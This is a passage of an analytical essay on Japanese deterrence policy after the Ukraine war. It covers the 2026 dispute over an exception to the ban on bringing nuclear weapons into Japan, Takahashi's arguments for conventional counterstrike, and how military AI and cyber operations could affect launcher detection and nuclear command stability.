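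Deterrence seems to have worked better. In March 2022 President Joe Biden ruled out direct intervention because a direct conflict between NATO and Russia would be "World War III", and he rejected a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Maeda concludes that the Russian threats mainly kept the United States and NATO from sending their own forces. The two effects are somewhat hard to separate, however, because fear of escalation also made Washington slow to supply tanks and aircraft, and for a time it barred Ukraine from firing American rockets into Russia. The threats probably limited the aid without stopping it.

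Maeda calls this analysis preliminary. Biden ruled out intervention so early that the United States may not have considered Ukraine worth a war. In April 2022 only 22% of Americans wanted to send troops to fight the Russians, but the pollsters' questions were not detailed enough to show whether nuclear fears were the reason. Maeda thinks the talk of "World War III" is a sign that nuclear weapons had an effect, but accepts that nobody can measure it until Western governments release their internal documents. The stability-instability paradox also cannot explain why Russia wanted to invade, since nuclear weapons at most made it safer for Russia to act on a motive it already had.

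The war therefore supports the book's claim that nuclear weapons have regained political importance, but it gives less support to the idea that states now regard them as weapons to use. When Maeda was writing, three years into the war, Russia had benefited from its nuclear weapons without firing them.

### Would the same shield protect China?

Maeda then asked how well such a "nuclear shield" would work for China if it tried to seize Taiwan. The cases are comparable in that the United States has no formal alliance with Ukraine or Taiwan, has promised neither of them nuclear protection, and has no forward deployments there that would draw it into a war almost automatically. Maeda focuses on capabilities because political resolve can change quickly and is hard to compare across countries, while forces take years to build.

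| Variable | Ukraine | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of nuclear forces | Russia matches the United States in strategic weapons and has an advantage in tactical ones | China is building up fast but has not reached parity |
| Balance of conventional forces | The gap between Russia and Ukraine was smaller than expected | Taiwan probably could not hold out alone indefinitely |
| Sustainability of indirect assistance | Outside powers could keep supplying Ukraine | A Chinese blockade would make supplying the island risky |

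In Ukraine, the United States could help a capable army without joining the war. It might not have that option in a war over Taiwan, since any supply convoy could meet Chinese forces. Washington would have to decide sooner whether to fight, and might have a stronger incentive to do so. Maeda infers that China would face a less predictable opponent and that China's nuclear shield would be relatively ineffective.

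The inference is plausible, but only one of the three variables, the nuclear balance, measures how dangerous it would be for Washington to intervene. The other two measure how much its intervention would be needed. A president with strong reasons to defend Taiwan might still hold back because of the danger. The nuclear balance is also changing quickly. Maeda accepts that the answer depends on the year war breaks out, and as China builds more warheads, its position will look more like Russia's.

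Japan differs from both cases because it has a formal American guarantee. If China could not deter Washington from defending Taiwan, it would have more reason to try to coerce Tokyo directly, as Ogi described.

### The 2026 dispute over bringing in nuclear weapons

How far Japan should go to strengthen the American guarantee became a political dispute in 2026, when the government considered an exception to the third non-nuclear principle, the ban on introducing nuclear weapons. Part of the difficulty is that Japan and the United States never agreed on what counts as introduction. In a 2022 working paper, the former foreign minister Katsuya Okada wrote that Japanese governments had maintained for more than half a century that the ban covered port calls by nuclear-armed ships. The American government disagreed. A 2010 inquiry confirmed that a record existed from the 1960 treaty negotiations.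 Under its terms, introducing nuclear weapons required prior consultation, but existing procedures for ships and aircraft entering Japan would continue.

The dispute centres on a statement Okada himself made as foreign minister in March 2010. He told the Diet that if, in an emergency, Japan could not be safe without allowing a temporary nuclear port call, the government of the day would stake its fate on the decision and explain it to the public. Later governments adopted this position, including that of Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who wrote in 2024, before taking office, that the ban was not realistic.

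Her government moved towards the exception gradually. In November 2025 Takaichi declined to confirm that the next National Security Strategy would keep the principles. The disarmament campaigner Akira Kawasaki noticed that at the Hiroshima and Nagasaki ceremonies in August 2026 she said Japan was upholding them, but not that it would continue to. Xinhua's *Senior Japanese official calls for allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies* (2026), citing Japanese press reports, said that by November the government was inclined to keep the three principles and add a written emergency exception to the third. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and its partner, the Japan Innovation Party, began working-level talks on the security documents on 10 November. Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026), citing the Asahi newspaper,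 reported that the government was also considering removing a reference to the principles from its rules on arms exports.

Supporters present the exception as a tidier version of existing policy. The broadcaster Nagasaki Culture Telecasting reported that a senior official asked how long Japan should go on citing Okada's answer. A military argument for the exception will also become more practical in the 2030s. The United States plans to put nuclear-armed cruise missiles on its attack submarines by 2034, and Albessard cites researchers who think those submarines could not both call at Japanese ports and carry out their deterrence mission unless Japan revised the ban.

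Opponents think that writing the exception down would change its meaning. In the same broadcast, Tsuyoshi Yamakawa, a 90-year-old survivor of the Nagasaki bombing, said that exceptions gain a force of their own. In a Diet committee on 19 November, the Communist legislator Taku Yamazoe accused the government of quoting Okada selectively, according to the party's newspaper, Akahata. They have a point, because Okada described a government that would depart from the rule in an emergency and answer for it politically. With a written exception, the same government could say it was merely following policy.

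Some people who accept the American nuclear umbrella still doubt that the principles should change. The Taiwanese site Newtalk, summarising a report in the Sankei newspaper, quoted a foreign ministry official who thought the risks outweighed the benefits, given how other countries would react. Many of the LDP's defence specialists saw little practical value in the change. In Jiji Press' *Deterrence Can Be Enhanced without Nonnuclear Rule Change* (2026), Atsuko Higashino, a professor at the University of Tsukuba, said Japan could strengthen deterrence without touching the principles. The public was also divided in a poll that Albessard cites, with 46% wanting to keep all three principles and 39% in favour of revising the ban on introducing nuclear weapons.

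The exception would be much more limited than nuclear sharing, in which the United States would station weapons permanently in Japan and give Tokyo a say in their use. Kawasaki notes that Takaichi has rejected sharing, though the Japan Innovation Party wants to discuss it. When Shigeru Ishiba raised the idea in 2024, shortly before becoming prime minister, Junichi Fukuda of the Sasakawa Peace Foundation wrote that its advocates first had to explain what they meant by it and why Japan needed it.

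Takahashi has made no known public statement on the exception. The 2019 book called for discussing deterrence without treating it as taboo. Since July 2026, Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi has also asked for nuclear policy debates "without taboo", according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). But someone can want an open debate and still oppose the exception.

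The question was still open on 6 December 2026. The Chinese state broadcaster China Central Television reported that the LDP's policy chief, Takayuki Kobayashi, had said on a Japanese programme that day that he did not rule out a written exception. Makoto Hamaguchi of the opposition Democratic Party for the People wanted to uphold the principles, and Yamazoe called an exception absolutely unacceptable. Local assemblies had sent the upper house nearly 300 statements supporting the principles in about a year. The government still planned to revise the documents before the end of December, although the Diet session was due to close on the 12th. Kawasaki had criticised this timing in November as contempt for parliament.

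## 2020 to 2026: conventional missiles, cyber operations and AI

Takahashi has taken clearer public positions on conventional missiles than on bringing nuclear weapons into Japan. He based these positions on an imbalance he described in 2017, in which China and North Korea could hit Japan with mobile missiles and Japan could not hit back. In 2019 he proposed that the allies deploy new ground-launched missiles, and in 2020 he argued that Japan should strike an attacker's launchers itself.

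### After the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet (later Russian) ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019. According to the Japan Institute of International Affairs' *「INF条約後」の核軍備管理・不拡散と日本* (2020), Washington was responding to a banned cruise missile that Russia had secretly built and deployed, though Moscow denied breaking the treaty. Washington was also thinking of China, which had hundreds of intermediate-range missiles and had never been bound by the treaty. The Diplomat's *The US and Japan After the INF Treaty* (2019) reported that Tokyo expected consultations about American missiles within months, although the missiles did not exist yet.

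Takahashi had already addressed the question with Eric Sayers, a former US Senate staff member, in *America and Japan in a Post-INF World* (2019). They put China's arsenal at 1,400 to 1,800 missiles with ranges covered by the INF Treaty. American forces in the region depended on a few bases, such as Kadena, Yokosuka and Guam, so a short, heavy strike on them might present the alliance with a fait accompli. The United States could respond only from ships and aircraft, which are expensive and carry few missiles. They called this difference the "strike gap".

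They wanted to begin with an anti-ship missile with a range of 500 to 1,000 km, because Japan's own reached only about 200 km. The launchers could stay in Guam or Alaska and move to Japan for exercises or in a crisis, when their arrival would signal resolve. Conventional land-attack missiles with ranges of 1,000 to 1,500 km could follow. By threatening China's interior, these might lead Beijing to divert money from ships, aircraft and missiles to defences.

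If the missiles would matter in a war, moving their launchers forward in a crisis would give China a reason to attack before they were ready to fire, a drawback Takahashi and Sayers did not discuss. They also hoped the land-attack missiles would bring China into arms control talks, as NATO's Pershing II missiles had helped to do with the Soviet Union. That comparison seems strained, because China would be trading away the largest arsenal of its kind, on which its regional strategy depends, for weapons the United States had not yet built.

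The United States has since put the idea of temporary deployment into practice by sending Japan the Typhon, a ground launcher that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The two governments describe the deployments as temporary and defensive. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, argued that this description was losing credibility.

### Strikes as a part of missile defence

In 2020 Takahashi and Satoshi Morimoto, a former defence minister, edited 『新たなミサイル軍拡競争と日本の防衛』 (*The New Missile Arms Race and Japan's Defence*). The journalist Yoshiko Sakurai (2020) drew on a contribution to it by Masashi Murano of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, to argue that the American withdrawal was not a whim of President Trump's. The United States had begun pressing Russia to comply by May 2013, nearly six years earlier.

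Takahashi made his clearest case for Japanese strikes in a NIDS commentary of October 2020. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe, about to leave office, had just called for a new policy by the end of the year on how to stop missiles. Takahashi argued that if Japan relied on interceptors alone, an attacker could line up many launchers undisturbed and fire more missiles at once than the defence could engage. He thought relying on strikes alone was no better, because mobile launchers are extremely hard to find and destroy, as the Gulf War of 1991 had shown.

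He proposed combining the two. Constant strikes would have what he called a "suppression effect" (制圧効果) even if they destroyed few launchers. They would harass the crews, cut the roads and bridges that heavy vehicles need, and damage the command systems that let launchers fire in unison. Missiles are harder to stop when they arrive together. In his hypothetical example, a defence can engage 20 missiles at once and recover within a minute. It could engage every missile in five waves of ten, a minute apart, but if all 50 arrived at the same moment, 30 would be unopposed.

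This is deterrence by denial, since the strikes make a missile attack less likely to succeed. In 2017 Takahashi presented strike forces and missile defences as alternatives. By 2020 he regarded strikes as the earliest stage of missile defence, before the missile leaves the ground. He also rejected the objection that American forces could carry out the strikes. He wrote that if the Americans contributed 100 units of effort and Japan 20, the extra 20 might be what stopped a nuclear missile.

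Takahashi denied that this amounted to pre-emption, because Japan would meet the first attack with interceptors and strike only if more attacks followed. But an attacker can prepare the first salvo without interference, so that salvo is the most likely to overwhelm the interceptors. Suppression would help only against later salvos. A government that took his account of saturation seriously would be tempted to strike earlier than he allowed.

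He was also too confident that Japanese missiles would not start an arms race. He pointed out that China already had about 2,000 missiles and North Korea several hundred. Japan's share of the combined defence spending of Japan, China, South Korea and Taiwan had fallen from 37.9% in 1998 to 16.7% in 2019. Over the same years, Chinese and Japanese spending had a correlation of 0.33, below the 0.42 needed for statistical significance. Each country's spending closely followed its own economy.

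The first two points are reasonable, but the correlation proves little. China could respond by changing what it buys within the same budget, and data from years when Japan had no such missiles cannot show how China would react to them. The argument is also in some tension with the 2019 article, in which he expected new missiles to alter Chinese spending. He could reply that those missiles were to be American, and his figures show a significant correlation of 0.63 between American and Chinese spending.

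In December 2022 the Japanese government decided to acquire counterstrike capability. Asia Pacific Initiative's *Acquiring counterstrike capabilities is no simple matter for Japan* (2023) noted that the accompanying defence programme placed this capability under integrated air and missile defence, and interpreted this as an attempt to strengthen denial. That is close to Takahashi's argument, but it does not show that he influenced the decision. The strategy, as quoted by The Japan Times, also referred to inflicting enough damage that an invasion would not be worthwhile, which sounds more like punishment. According to Khalid's *The growing arms race across the East China Sea* (2026), the defence ministry confirmed the first operational deployment of long-range missiles on 31 March 2026, at army bases in Kumamoto and Shizuoka.

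### When a conventional strike threatens nuclear forces

Japanese governments have held since 1956 that the constitution permits strikes on missile bases if Japan has no other means of defence. They also hold that it forbids weapons useful only for devastating another country, such as intercontinental missiles. Takahashi argued that precise conventional missiles were permissible because they were "counterforce" weapons, meant for military targets rather than cities. The targets he listed were mobile launchers, missile stores and command facilities.

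That may answer the constitutional objection, but in nuclear strategy counterforce is more destabilising than threatening cities, because an enemy whose launchers are threatened may fear losing its second-strike capability. The American political scientist Daryl Press told a NIDS symposium in December 2023 that growing accuracy was making this threat more serious. By his figures, the typical miss distance of the best American ballistic missiles had shrunk from 183 metres in the mid-1980s to about 60 metres. He expected that conventional weapons would soon be able to carry out most of a counterforce attack. Equal cuts in two nuclear arsenals would then offer less protection, because they would reduce the number of targets without limiting the conventional weapons that could attack them.

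Harold Trinkunas and Herbert Lin (2026), in their *Introduction* to a roundtable in the Texas National Security Review, added that an attacker might also take the risk because it expected the victim to hesitate to answer a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, even after losing much of its nuclear force. They shared Brooks's 2017 concern that a conventional attack on shared command systems could look like a disarming strike. Attacks on missile systems that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads create the same risk.

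Takahashi's targets include both the launchers and the command systems that raise this problem. He treated the possibility that an attacker might fire nuclear missiles as a reason to strike more launchers. His commentary does not discuss how the attacker would interpret the strikes. The danger is probably greater with North Korea than with China. A modest number of Japanese missiles could hardly disarm China, but North Korea has a smaller force and might have to assume that American strikes would accompany Japan's.

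Some evidence does support Takahashi's emphasis on conventional forces. Trinkunas and Lin note that Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has used drones and missiles against Russia's Black Sea Fleet and oil industry without provoking a nuclear response. They think such weapons may give non-nuclear states a way to deter nuclear ones. But these strikes may not show how a nuclear state would respond to attacks on mobile launchers that might carry nuclear missiles, which are very different targets from oil refineries.

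### AI and the search for launchers

Takahashi's position on AI and nuclear stability is not well documented. Neither the 2019 article nor the 2020 commentary mentions AI or cyber operations. In 2023 he published 『現代戦略論』, on modern strategy, and 『ウクライナ戦争はなぜ終わらないのか』, on Ukraine as a war of the digital age. Given those subjects, he likely has views on military AI, but the subjects alone don't show what his views are. His reasoning about missiles can be compared with arguments about AI because it depends partly on how hard launchers are to find.

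Press thinks mobile launchers are becoming easier to find. Drones, radar satellites and unattended ground sensors collect far more data than Cold War systems did, and AI helps analysts pick out a moving target from the background. He objects to judging each sensor separately, because a country searching for launchers would combine data from many sensors with years of peacetime observation of patrol routes and habits.

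Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a country has 100 mobile launchers with one missile each. An attacker destroys every launcher it finds, and its missile defences then stop 80% of the missiles fired in return.

| | Attacker finds 50 | Attacker finds 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers left | 50 | 10 |
| Missiles intercepted | 40 | 8 |
| Missiles that get through | 10 | 2 |

The attacker finds less than twice as many launchers, but retaliation falls by four-fifths. If each interception is independent, the chance that no retaliatory missile gets through rises from about 1 in 70,000 to about 1 in 9. Attacking is still very risky if the missiles are nuclear, but the defender has to worry that its rival might do it anyway, and may disperse its launchers or fire early.

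Takahashi's suppression effect relies on the same combination of strikes and interceptors. Japan would use these forces to survive an attack, but a neighbour could see them as a means of blocking its retaliation after an American first strike. Tong Zhao raised a similar fear in a 2017 account of Japan's missile defences.

The weak point in the illustration is the assumption that finding a launcher means destroying it. In *人工知能技術が核抑止に及ぼす影響*, a study for NIDS, Koichi Arie (2020) cited a 2017 experiment in which a neural network found surface-to-air missile sites in satellite images of south-eastern China with about 98% accuracy. Those sites stay in place for long periods. Mobile launchers are harder to find because crews can disguise them and AI systems have few images of them to learn from, compared with images of ordinary trucks. Arie also cited Joseph Johnson of Lawrence Livermore National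 Laboratory, who thought an attacker would need almost complete certainty about its targets and that AI was unlikely to provide it.

Arie wrote in August 2020, and AI has improved enormously since. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz (2026) makes an objection that depends less on image recognition. An attacker must track all the launchers at once, send their positions to its forces and hit them before they move. Horowitz accepts that the danger would grow if AI, communications and strike weapons advanced faster than experts expected. Trinkunas and Lin add that defenders can feed false information to sensors or corrupt an AI system's training data, which might leave an attacker too unsure to strike.

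Takahashi also thought that launchers are hard to destroy, and based his argument on this. If AI made launchers easier to find, Japanese strikes would be more effective than he assumed in 2020, but nuclear-armed neighbours would also have more reason to fear them.

### Less time to decide

The risk of losing launchers also affects how quickly leaders think they have to act. Arie noted that hypersonic and stealthy missiles reduce the time between warning and impact, and so create demand for AI in warning systems. According to Horowitz, AI could also add pressure by speeding up conventional war, because a government might fear defeat before it can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. It might then prepare to launch on warning of an attack, or authorize commanders in advance to fire.

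Earlier false alarms show how even a little time to check a warning can help. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov checked with the ground radar operators, who had seen nothing, and judged that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He reported a malfunction, and investigators later found that sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

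An officer with an AI system might be less inclined to doubt it. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without a good but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid missed events it failed to report, and followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Warning systems would be especially hard to test, because there is hardly any data from real nuclear attacks to train them on.

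The same technology could speed up detection and so give leaders more time to check warnings. Trinkunas and Lin think AI could also help leaders separate real signals from noise and recognise chances to de-escalate. Horowitz expects the decision to automate to depend largely on a country's confidence in its second-strike forces. Countries that trust those forces have little need to automate dangerous decisions, while vulnerable ones, such as North Korea, may be more tempted. If he is right, a successful Japanese suppression campaign could push Pyongyang towards the hair-trigger arrangements that Japan should most want to avoid.

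Japan is also considering faster command systems. The Defense Science and Technology Board's *指揮統制支援と無人アセットへのAI活用推進* (April 2026) described AI that could combine information in real time, predict events and propose actions to commanders. The board advises the defence ministry and was not stating official policy. The paper covers conventional command, but the American systems Japan works with may not separate conventional and nuclear functions.

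The American military plans to link its sensors and weapons in a single network, and Arie thought AI introduced for conventional operations might eventually reach nuclear command as well. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control*, his paper for the 2023 symposium, he wanted allies to ask Washington which nuclear functions would use AI and whether this would weaken deterrence. In November 2024, as Horowitz describes it, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to keep nuclear weapons under human control. This deals with only part of the problem, because an AI system could still supply the warning on which a human acts.

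### Cyber threats to nuclear command

Tsuchiya, not Takahashi, wrote the 2019 book's chapter on cyber threats to nuclear control. Akiyama and colleagues list its subjects as cyberspace and information technology, hybrid warfare and strategic stability, and the pursuit of a robust system.

In a 2023 paper, Arie explains that intruders could disrupt early warning, block launch orders, or damage missile launch software. Any of these might prevent retaliation even if every warhead survived. Disconnecting the computers from the internet is not a complete defence. The Stuxnet malware, uncovered in 2010, reached isolated machines at an Iranian enrichment plant, probably on a USB drive, and damaged more than 1,000 centrifuges.

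Conventional and nuclear forces also share some command systems, so in a local war the United States, China or Russia might unintentionally disable part of an opponent's nuclear command while attacking its conventional networks.

Arie also explains why no one has yet carried out a significant attack of this kind on a nuclear power. Governments probably expect severe retaliation, and the United States and China are both vulnerable. An attacker would have trouble knowing whether the operation had worked, and its malware could spread back to its own networks. Trinkunas and Lin think cyber espionage can also be stabilising, because it can help each side understand the other's intentions. But that benefit is uncertain in a crisis, because a government that finds an intruder in its nuclear network may not be able to tell spying from preparation for an attack.

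Arie raises a separate problem for countries under the American umbrella. An adversary might jam Japanese satellites or break into Japanese command systems while leaving American ones alone. He wants Japan and the United States to agree in advance which attacks they would answer together and which Japan would handle alone. Otherwise an adversary could use such attacks as the kind of limited probes Takahashi described in 2012.
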